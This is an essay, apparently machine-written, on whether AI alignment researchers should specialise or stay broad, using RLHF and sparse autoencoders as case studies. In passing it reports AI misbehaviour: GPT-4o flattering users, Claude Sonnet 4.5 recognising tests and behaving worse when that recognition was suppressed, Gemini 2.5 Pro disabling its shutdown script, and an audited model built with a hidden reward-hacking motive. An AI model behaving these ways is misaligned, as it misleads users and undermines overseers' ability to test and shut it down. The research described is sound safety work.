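# Breadth or depth: how specialised should an AI alignment researcher be when methods change quickly?

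## What specialists, generalists and T-shaped researchers are

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Its methods change quickly, partly because new models keep replacing the ones researchers had learned to study, and partly because most ideas in the field fail. In *AGI safety career advice*, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo (2023) told newcomers to expect failures of whole research directions as well as single projects, because a few successes account for most of what research achieves.

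Because methods change quickly, it is hard for researchers to decide how to spend their time. A researcher who spends five years on one method may become one of the few people who know it well, and then find that hardly anyone uses it. Spreading those years over six methods reduces that risk, but the researcher may never be the best person to ask about any of them. Three common answers are to go deep, stay broad, or combine one deep skill with breadth.

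### The profiles

A *specialist* has experience mostly in one method or one narrow area. A *generalist* has experience in several methods or areas. A *T-shaped researcher* has one deep skill, the upright of the T, and working knowledge of several others, the crossbar.

In *successive specialisation*, a researcher goes deep in one area for some years, then deliberately goes deep in another. This differs from drifting between topics because the researcher gains depth before each move. In *The Mastery Shift*, the management writer Lynda Gratton gives workers in general much the same advice under the name "serial mastery". She advises them to make an educated guess about which skills will be valuable, choose among those skills by what they love, go very deep, and be ready to move into another area later.

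Writers on careers have named most other combinations of breadth and depth after letters or symbols. *T-Shaped Competencies in Academic and IT Service Synergies*, by Schwarzová, Walletzký and colleagues, lists I-shaped people (deep in one domain), dash-shaped people (broad, with no deep expertise), H-shaped people (deep in two domains that they can connect) and M-shaped people (several specialisms, with less depth in each). According to The Irish Times' *Swimming through the employee shape alphabet soup* (2022), M-shaped people mostly add specialisms while working, and many have had more than one career, so they roughly resemble successive specialists after twenty years.

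### Where the term "T-shaped" comes from

Many accounts credit the term "T-shaped" to the journalist David Guest, who wrote in *The Independent* in September 1991 about employers' search for "hybrid" computer managers with both business and technical skills. Schwarzová and colleagues trace the term to that article, and Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, quotes it as the earliest example in its entry for *T-shaped*. But Guest wrote of "individuals known as T-shaped People", which suggests that the phrase was already in circulation. D. L. Johnston had published "Scientists Become Managers: The 'T'-Shaped Man" in an engineering management journal in 1978, and the consultancy McKinsey used "T-shaped man" internally in the 1980s when recruiting and developing its staff. According to *The Irish Times*, which spells the name Johnson, the 1978 article argued that managers needed in-depth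 knowledge of their own specialism plus a broad understanding of areas such as finance, production and marketing.

By 2000 people were using the term to discuss the training of scientists. Word Spy quotes a report on Jelinski, then vice chancellor for research at Louisiana State University, who wanted scientists with depth in a discipline such as biology and "arms" to reach out to other disciplines. Tim Brown, chief executive of the design firm IDEO, did much to popularise the term, giving it what Freund et al. call a big boost.

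Brown meant something slightly different by it. In the Chief Executive interview *IDEO CEO Tim Brown*, the upright is a depth of skill that lets a person contribute, and the crossbar is a disposition to collaborate, which consists of empathy and enthusiasm for other people's disciplines. Brown said that people with only the upright, who are I-shaped, each argue for their own discipline, so meetings turn into negotiations and end in compromise. People with only the crossbar, he said, struggle because they cannot build anything and their colleagues do not respect them. Brown was explaining a hiring policy at a firm that depends on group design work, and his account applies only in part to research, because an agreeable temperament will not help much when a researcher's main method stops working.

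Software engineering offers a version of the T-shape that is closer to the alignment researcher's problem. Meyer (2014), in *Crossing the Is and doting on the Ts*, reports a principle that the software engineer Barry Boehm had learned from Simon Ramo, co-founder of the aerospace company TRW. The principle is to hire people who have mastered one area in depth and then branched out to learn about many others. In this version the crossbar consists of knowledge, and depth comes first. Ngo recommends the same order for research on AI governance, where newcomers should pick one topic, try to become an expert on it, and let broader knowledge grow outwards from there. Ngo thinks starting with grand strategy is a bad plan.

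Working knowledge of a method should mean somewhat more than *interactional expertise*, a concept of the sociologists Collins and Evans, which they discuss in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015). *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* summarises it as the ability to speak the language of a discipline without the ability to practise it. A researcher with interactional expertise in a method can follow a seminar on it and ask a sensible question. A researcher with working knowledge can also run a standard version of the method, perhaps slowly and with someone else's code, and can tell when it has gone wrong. The difference matters when a method falls out of favour, because a researcher who can only talk about its replacement still has to learn to use it.

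There is little direct evidence about T-shaped researchers, a gap that Schwarzová and colleagues also point out. They surveyed 24 volunteers from one Czech computer science faculty. All of them thought T-shaped knowledge was useful in research, and more than three quarters said they actively studied outside their main field. The survey did not compare how T-shaped researchers and others had fared.

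### Five layers of skill

Whether a person counts as deep or broad depends on what one treats as a single subject. For example, a researcher might spend three years training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a language model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Some of what they learn will apply much more widely than the rest.

| Layer | What this person knows | What would make it lose its use |
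|---|---|---|
| Tool | One team's training code, its settings, and the viewer for inspecting the parts it finds | The team moves to other software |
| Method | How to train an SAE: how many parts to allow, how hard to penalise the use of many at once, how to spot a part that is an artefact of training | Researchers stop using SAEs |
| Problem | How to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and which past explanations turned out to be wrong | The field solves the problem or gives up on it |
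| Discipline | Machine learning: how networks train, the linear algebra and statistics behind them, how to program experiments on large models | AI systems stop being neural networks |
| General research skill | Choosing a question, designing a control, distrusting a result that looks too good, writing it up | Very little, unless AI systems take over the judgement involved |

Skill in the tool and the method is *method-specific*, meaning it is useful only while people use them. Skill further down the table is *transferable*. The same work usually builds both. Ngo recommends replicating papers because it teaches people to implement algorithms, debug experiments and interpret results. Those abilities are useful in other work too. So if people stopped using SAEs, some of what this researcher learned in the three years would no longer be useful, but the rest would be. Someone who had mostly adjusted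 settings in an existing codebase would have less useful skill left than someone who had kept asking whether the parts meant anything.

Methods also tend to fade gradually. A technique can stop being the field's main hope but remain in use as a tool, so skill in it keeps some of its value. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool while introducing a new variant.

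General research skill has the least clear boundary. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes *research taste* as an intuitive understanding of what good research looks like, informed by a deep understanding of the domain. If he is right, some of what feels like general judgement is specific to one problem or discipline. The SAE researcher could probably use most of that judgement with another interpretability method, but less of it in AI governance.

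Working with a broad range of tools and methods may also deepen a researcher's understanding of fundamentals. *Expert Generalists*, an article about software developers, distinguishes two kinds of expertise, detailed command of one domain and the ability to learn quickly and see the principles beneath changing tools. It argues that developers who move between languages and kinds of problem can look like dabblers, but that they gain a lasting grasp of principles by repeatedly looking below the surface differences. This claim is based on practice, not measurement, but it does explain why a generalist need not be shallow.

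### Specialist in what?

Two interpretability specialists can stand to lose very different amounts when a method falls out of favour, because one may specialise in a method and the other in a problem. Suppose the first has spent three years training SAEs on language models, then image models, then models of proteins. This researcher specialises in a method and works on several problems. The second has spent three years studying whether a model knows things that it conceals from its users, using SAEs, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and behavioural tests. This researcher specialises in a problem and is a generalist in methods. If SAEs fall out of use, only the first researcher has to start again.

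Large statistical studies of scientists have to settle this question of layer before they can count anyone. Risha, Lin and colleagues, in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, sorted journal articles into 292 fields and gave each scientist a specialisation score:

S = (papers in the scientist's most frequent field) ÷ (all the scientist's papers)

Researchers who score 0.5 or more count as specialists, and the rest count as generalists. On this measure, the share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. But each field is about as broad as molecular biology or discrete mathematics. An alignment researcher who moved from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, to SAEs and then to testing models for dangerous abilities might well stay within one field and count as a specialist. These findings are therefore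 evidence about moving between neighbouring sciences, and bear only indirectly on the choice between two alignment methods.

The score also depends on the period it covers. Imagine a successive specialist who writes ten papers in one field, then ten in a second, then ten in a third. Over the whole career the score is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33, which makes this person a generalist. But any ten consecutive papers cover at most two of the fields, so at least five share a field and the score never drops below 0.5. Counted ten papers at a time, the same person is always a specialist. Risha and colleagues used both kinds of count. With a moving window of ten papers, they found that 77% of scientists stayed consistently on one side of the 0.5 line, and so regarded specialising as a fairly stable personal trait. However, this method would classify both the successive specialist and someone who never left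 their first field as consistent specialists.

### Two meanings of "generalist" in AI safety

People who work in AI safety often use "generalist" for someone who does no research at all. Topaz (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, applies the word to programme managers, operators, chiefs of staff, founders and people who build the field by running courses and communities. Another 2026 post, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, which draws on eight interviews with AI safety organisations, uses it for professionals with deep expertise in operations, organisation-building and research management. A commenter on that post objected that each of these jobs is a specialism, and the post acknowledges that the label can play down specialised skill. The objection seems correct, since an experienced finance director is as much a specialist as anyone who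 trains sparse autoencoders. Topaz partly allows for this by separating "hard ops" such as finance and law, where professional expertise counts most, from "soft ops" such as programme management, where knowing the AI safety field counts for more.

The double meaning of "generalist" can mislead people about their own careers. Topaz argues that organisations find generalists harder to hire than researchers, but means people who run programmes and organisations. The argument has no bearing on how widely a researcher should read, though a young researcher could take it as a reason to learn five methods instead of one. From here on, "generalist" means a researcher with broad experience, and staff in operations and management are "non-research generalists".

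### What it means for a skill to hold its value

A skill can hold its value in several senses. It can continue to lead to influential research, keep a researcher employable, keep their pay up, or remain useful for making AI safe. Advice about specialising often treats these as the same, but a skill can do one without the others.

Specialists and generalists have each come out ahead on different measures of research impact. ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone. Long live the specialist!* reports an analysis of more than 30,000 biomedical researchers in which specialising brought a significant and long-lasting advantage in career impact. Risha and colleagues found that, among interdisciplinary teams, those made up of generalists were 31% more likely than those made up of specialists to produce a highly disruptive paper, meaning one that later authors tend to cite while disregarding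 the work it built on. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns individual careers and the second concerns what teams produce. A researcher who wants a strong record could sensibly choose a different profile from one who wants to overturn an accepted idea.

In Gratton's account, twentieth-century general managers knew a little about everything in one company, which employed them for life in return. Much of this broad knowledge was of no use to other employers, so a senior manager at Ford could not easily have moved to Cadbury's. A researcher who knows a bit about every internal system at one AI company could have the same difficulty.

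Usefulness to safety is the hardest of these to observe, and the job market is a poor guide to it. Companies adopted RLHF widely, so skill in it can command a good salary whether or not further work on it makes AI safer. Ngo raises a similar doubt about research on supervising more capable models, because some of it could advance AI capabilities as much as control over AI systems. Ngo was not optimistic that any current direction in the mathematical theory of alignment would work out, but thought that even partial success could matter a great deal. That makes the theory a risky subject to build a career on, but possibly a good one for the field to have people working on. If ten researchers each spend a decade on a different unlikely idea and one idea works, the field may have done well, but the other nine researchers will have to find something else to work on.

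## How RLHF and sparse autoencoders rose and what became of them

RLHF and SAEs both attracted a great deal of effort from alignment researchers. AI companies now routinely train their models with RLHF, although cheaper substitutes have replaced some of its parts. SAEs were the main hope of many interpretability researchers from late 2023 until early 2025, but are now one tool among several.

### How RLHF works

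People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they cannot write down a rule for producing good ones. RLHF turns these judgements into a training signal in three steps. First, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one, many thousands of times over. Second, developers train another network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the gap between two of them predicts which answer people will pick:

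P(person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to increase this quantity:

average r(answer) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want. A model that optimises the score too hard tends to produce answers whose scores are too high.

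### How RLHF became routine

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 comparisons from a person. OpenAI researchers then used it to train language models, first to summarise text and later to follow instructions in general. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those from a version of GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT followed that November, and other developers soon used RLHF for their own chatbots.

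Later methods removed different parts of the procedure. *AI feedback* uses a model instead of a person in the first step. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a model applied written principles to judge which answers were less harmful, while people still judged helpfulness.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It relies on a mathematical shortcut. The model that does best on the objective above satisfies

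r(answer) = β × log(p(answer) ÷ p₀(answer)) + c

where p is the trained model's probability of giving that answer, p₀ is the starting model's, and c depends only on the prompt. The formula for people's preferences uses only the difference between two scores, so c cancels out. Developers can therefore put the rest of the right-hand side into that formula and train the model on people's choices directly. DPO is much simpler to run, and Meta used it for its Llama 3 models in 2024.

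*Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks* keeps only the third step. A program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code, and the result is the reward. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made this approach prominent.

RLHF stayed in use as these methods spread. DeepSeek trained R1 with automatic checks for maths and code, but used reward models of human preferences for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company thought one likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Alignment researchers had long warned that a model trained on approval might learn to win approval at the expense of being useful, so their knowledge of RLHF's weaknesses applied directly to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

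Developers publish few details about how they train models, so it is hard to say how much human comparisons still contribute in 2026. The reinforcement learning step is certainly widely used, including for purposes that have little to do with chatbots. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model to describe another model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Their reward was calculated without human ratings, but they kept a KL penalty, which helped keep the descriptions readable.

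### How sparse autoencoders work

An obvious way to study activations is to see what makes each neuron, a single unit inside the network, respond. Early work found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, as the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

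An SAE tries to undo this mixing. It converts an activation x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Calling the rebuilt version x̂, a standard SAE learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry is called a *latent*, and researchers work out what it stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They hoped that each latent would match one concept. Because an SAE needs no labelled examples, it could also reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

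Excitement grew quickly after October 2023, when Anthropic published promising results from a one-layer model. In May 2024 the company extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that latent, the model brought up the bridge constantly. OpenAI trained a large SAE on GPT-4 the following month, and Google DeepMind released several hundred SAEs for its open Gemma models that summer.

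In one early warning, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a model runs on an SAE's reconstructed activations instead of its own, its predictions usually become about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

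### Google DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE's latents against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for indirect evidence. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, the technique should already be competitive with simpler methods on some useful task. In March 2025 they published their results on one such task, detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose.

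The simpler method was a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, using weights fitted to labelled examples. The SAE version was a similar classifier that used only one or a few latents. The team expected it to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

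They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts to a Gemma 2 chat model. Some of the harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, text meant to get round a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

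On unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, it did very well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

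Part of the reason seems to be that the SAEs discarded information that mattered for recognising harmful intent in new settings. In one follow-up, the team trained linear probes on activations that the SAEs had rebuilt. On familiar prompts, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes trained on the original activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gap grew to between 0.04 and 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts.

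SAEs did help in one way, by showing that only the harmless training data contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team fixed the data before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues said this experiment alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using SAEs for classification, steering a model's behaviour and removing knowledge from it. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

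### What defenders of SAEs replied

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a classifier that coped better with unfamiliar data. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. The DeepMind team partly agreed, writing that they had become much less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here.

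Marks preferred tests in which people use their understanding of the latents. For example, if a classifier that predicts someone's occupation from a biography has learned to rely on gender, and no available data separates gender from occupation, a researcher could find the latents that represent gender and switch them off. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully, but he acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since worked well on the same task, which made their success less impressive.

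He also thought some of the bad news should count against interpretability as a whole. If a linear probe is used only as a classifier, and nobody examines what it has learned, its better results show that the task did not need interpretability. This would be worse for someone choosing a specialism than the failure of one method, because switching to another interpretability tool would not help.

Nanda replied that several pieces of evidence had changed his mind, and that if the tool were as good as people had hoped, they should have found convincing uses for it more easily. I don't think this decisively answers Marks's technical point, but it does justify a team's decision about what to work on for the next year.

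### The pragmatic turn

The DeepMind team went further in December 2025, when Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They wanted each project to have a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the real goal. They regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of active latents, because nobody knew whether a better score made SAEs more useful.

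Their main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened that recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. SAEs offered no improvement over this simpler technique. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the post came out, Nanda listed this work among the cases that had influenced him.

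In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team didn't need access to activations to find out why. They read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. Once they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The team now recommends trying simple methods first and checking after about two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. This suits researchers who know several methods, because someone who knows only SAEs cannot easily tell when reading a transcript would be enough. The team's members disagreed about how much of this caution was wise. Some discoveries take longer to show promise, and the team accepts in its post that part of the field should keep doing open-ended basic research.

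### SAEs and their rivals in 2026

SAEs and similar tools remained in use. In March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's negative results, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps behind some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers using a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. In May 2026 Anthropic was still using features of this kind in alignment audits, and was working on one of their weaknesses, which is that two features can look alike when researchers read the passages that activate them, even if only one of them affects what the model does.

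To measure the problem, the company's researchers assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one in each group that changed the model's answer. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would average 0.5. With the usual descriptions Claude scored 0.446, barely better than guessing. When it was also told which later features each one influenced, its score improved to 0.355. These cases were deliberately hard, but they show that a researcher can safely conclude little from a feature's apparent meaning.

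SAEs now compete with newer tools, such as the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. An NLA works like an SAE but uses ordinary text in place of the list of latents. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description, and both are trained to bring the result closer to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. Automated auditors with NLAs identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Auditors without NLAs identified it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

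For this kind of audit, NLAs look better than SAEs, though they still failed at least 85% of the time on a single artificial example. Their descriptions also include made-up details, and they take a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens (short pieces of text) about each activation. Monitoring for something already known still takes far less compute with a linear probe.

Other researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early puzzles and that most neurons make sense by themselves. If he is right, most neurons didn't need the untangling that researchers built SAEs to do. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses they examined had one main function and only 2% to 4%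 remained unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret fewer than 2% of neurons by their most generous measure.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters asks whether it would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns new to the model. The practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Simple trained classifiers have therefore held up well against both SAEs and neurons.

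In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities much like DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and that it now favoured work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The priorities changed partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less, and partly because investigators want to know what led AI systems to misbehave in real incidents. Demand for people who can study a model's internals has therefore grown at Anthropic, even though the original plan for doing so is no longer the team's main aim.

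### Which skills lasted

Neither method went out of use, but the skills needed to work on each one changed.

| Method | Skills that lost value | Skills that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Tuning the original reinforcement learning software; training reward models for tasks that a program can check; collecting human comparisons that an AI system can now make | Designing a reward; spotting how a model exploits it; limiting drift from the starting model; judging whether raters' choices can be trusted |
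| SAEs | Improving the trade-off between rebuilding error and the number of active latents; guessing a latent's role from its top examples alone | Extracting and altering activations; testing whether a feature causes a behaviour; finding accidental patterns in data; comparing a new tool with a simple one |

The reinforcement learning software is the clearest case of a tool being replaced by a better one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with an algorithm called PPO, which needs an extra network to estimate future rewards. A newer algorithm, GRPO, doesn't need that network because it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO for the NLAs they trained on open models. Someone who understood why PPO worked could learn GRPO fairly quickly.

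Knowledge of RLHF also became useful to interpretability researchers. The hidden motive in Anthropic's auditing test was to get high scores from the reward models used in RLHF, even where those models were known to be wrong. Researchers had to understand how reward models fail before they could build the test.

Some careers show the same carry-over. Subhash Kantamneni led a study in early 2025 that found SAEs rarely beat simple probes, and a year later he was a lead author on the NLA paper. Marks, who had defended SAEs, co-wrote it. Lindsey led the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku and then set out Anthropic's new priorities. All of them knew the problem well enough to work on it with a different tool. But they are among the field's most successful researchers, and people who learned SAEs and then failed to find another research job would not appear in this record.

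### Are these two cases typical?

RLHF and SAEs are unusual because they became popular. Most research ideas never attract enough people for their decline to be noticed, and their specialists may find it harder to move on because fewer employers recognise what they know. So these two histories probably make specialising look safer than it is.

Research programmes can also end for reasons unrelated to a particular method. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the mathematical theory of alignment for over a decade, put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year goal and dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic to continue similar work.

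The timescales vary just as much. RLHF took five years to go from a simulated backflip to ChatGPT, and it was still part of commercial training in 2025. A doctoral student who started on SAEs in October 2023 would have seen a leading team step back from them in the second year and, by the start of the fourth, read arguments that neurons had been interpretable all along. To find out which pattern is more common, someone would have to follow many alignment agendas, including obscure ones, for several years and record what their researchers did next.

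## The case for deep expertise in one method

A researcher who specialises in one method is betting that the benefits of depth will outweigh the loss if the method declines. The strongest case for that bet combines four claims. Reaching the frontier of an area takes years, so nobody can do it in many. Only people at the frontier can see which problems are still open. Collaborators and employers look for the person who is best at something. Mastering one method also teaches a researcher what it takes to master the next.

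### Reaching the frontier takes years

The economics paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that innovation gets harder for individuals as knowledge accumulates, because new inventors must learn much of what earlier ones discovered before they can add to it. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but either way each person can do less innovative work alone, so inventors rely more on teams.

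Jones looked for signs of this in a large set of data on individual inventors. Age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all rose over time, according to a blog post that reproduces the paper's summary (Organizations and Markets, *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge*, 2009). Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more accumulated knowledge. Surprisingly, age at first invention hardly differed between fields, which suggests that people entering such fields cope mostly by narrowing what they learn. Risha and colleagues similarly found that the share of generalists among scientists has fallen since the 1960s.

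*As Science Evolves* estimates that 941,000 journal articles were published worldwide in 2006, with output growing by about 5.5% a year. At that rate, output doubles roughly every 13 years. If a researcher reads the same number of papers every year, the share of new papers they read would halve in that time.

This part of the case is weaker in alignment because the field is much younger than most sciences. Most work on interpreting language models with SAEs dates from late 2023 or after, so a capable newcomer can probably read the important papers in months. The underlying machine learning takes longer to learn, as does the skill of telling a real effect from an artefact. But if a researcher can reach the frontier of a method in only a year, going deep in a second method doesn't take long either.

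Jones's argument also assumes that newcomers still need the old knowledge. When one method replaces another, newcomers may be able to skip much of that knowledge and start almost level with a veteran.

### What experts see that newcomers miss

Early research on chess suggested that experts differ from other people mainly in what they notice. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) recounts that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered better moves than strong players below master level. He had expected the masters to consider more moves and look further ahead, but the weaker players also searched widely and deeply.

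In a later experiment, a master, a good club player and a novice each saw a position from the middle of a game for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it. On the first attempt they correctly placed 16, 8 and 4 pieces. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, each player placed only two or three correctly. So the master's advantage came from having learned to see familiar groups of pieces as single units, not from a better memory in general.

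Physicists also see problems differently from beginners. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on a slope. The doctoral students grouped problems that looked quite different but depended on the same law, such as conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem against 30.

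A researcher who has trained many SAEs may have a similar advantage. They may recognise that a latent a newcomer would take to stand for a concept is an artefact of training, and may realise that two odd results have the same cause. Noticing such things is one way to find an open problem. However, the experimenters chose the tasks in the chess and physics studies, so those studies do not show that experts are better at choosing research questions.

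The master's advantage depended on patterns that the random boards lacked. A specialist in one method could lose their advantage in the same way, because a new method may produce patterns they have never seen.

### Why specialists get noticed

*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner, 2022), the study that the ETH Board publicised, is the best evidence here that other scientists reward specialists. It divided the careers of 29,197 biomedical researchers into three-year periods and measured how specialised each person was in each period.

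They used the standard subject headings that indexers at the US National Library of Medicine attach to papers. For each heading they calculated

R = (share of the researcher's papers with the heading) ÷ (share of all papers with the heading)

They then divided R − 1 by the statistical uncertainty in R, which gives less weight to headings that appear on only one or two of the researcher's papers. If one paper in a thousand carries a certain heading, a researcher with that heading on 10 of 20 papers scores about 2.6 for it, and one with it on 2 of 20 scores about 1.3. They took the 90th percentile of these scores as the researcher's overall specialisation, so it reflected the topics the person worked on most.

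The team compared each researcher with themselves at other times, so differences in talent between people cannot alone explain the results. When a researcher's specialisation was one standard deviation higher, their papers from that period received about 25% more citations each. The advantage was as large as 75% early in a career. It shrank with experience, but was still well above 10% in mid-career and disappeared only 25 to 35 years after first publication. Researchers who published less than their peers gained more from specialising.

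De Rassenfosse and colleagues think visibility explains part of this. An unknown young researcher can build a reputation more easily in one small community than in several, and may later carry it elsewhere. They also suspect that scientific institutions reward narrow work, partly because interdisciplinary work looks risky. Early citations then help a researcher win jobs and grants, which lead to more citations. They do not claim that any of this is good for science.

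The study's samples limit what an alignment researcher can take from it. Everyone in the main sample had published at least 100 papers, so it leaves out specialists whose careers ended when their topic collapsed early. A second sample, of people with 75 to 99 papers, gave similar results, but these people had also succeeded.

The study also measured how narrowly people focused on topics, and a narrow focus doesn't always mean using one method. Someone who always worked where Alzheimer's disease, electrophysiology and drug discovery meet would count as highly specialised. An alignment researcher who uses several methods on one problem probably would too.

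Researchers who changed their topics more from one three-year period to the next tended to have more impact afterwards, although research on individual papers has found a *pivot penalty*, a fall in impact when people work further from their earlier work. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also suggest that generalists may struggle to keep up with several fast-moving fields at once. This possibility is relevant to alignment, and other researchers have examined it among mathematicians after the Soviet collapse.

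There is less evidence on employers. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite earlier work that found more specialised professors of linguistics and sociology earned more. They also speculate that broad researchers might have a better choice of stable, well-paid jobs outside universities. If so, a study of academics would miss some of the rewards of breadth.

Employers also have reason to want specialists for their teams, because if nobody can master everything a project needs, the team needs someone who knows each part well. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that specialists working together may be the best way to produce unusual combinations of ideas, until they become too narrow to understand one another easily. Brown made a similar complaint about I-shaped people at IDEO. In alignment, a reputation as the best person in a method also depends on other people continuing to want that method.

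### Does mastering one method help with the next?

Specialising in one method is much less risky if part of the expertise carries over to other methods, and research on historians offers some evidence that it does. The National Research Council describes a study that tested historians and high-achieving secondary school students on facts about the American Revolution. Historians who specialised in other subjects knew only about a third of the answers, and several students outscored several historians. But the historians, including those who worked on Asia or the Middle Ages, were far better at interpreting documents. They considered alternative explanations and checked sources against each other.

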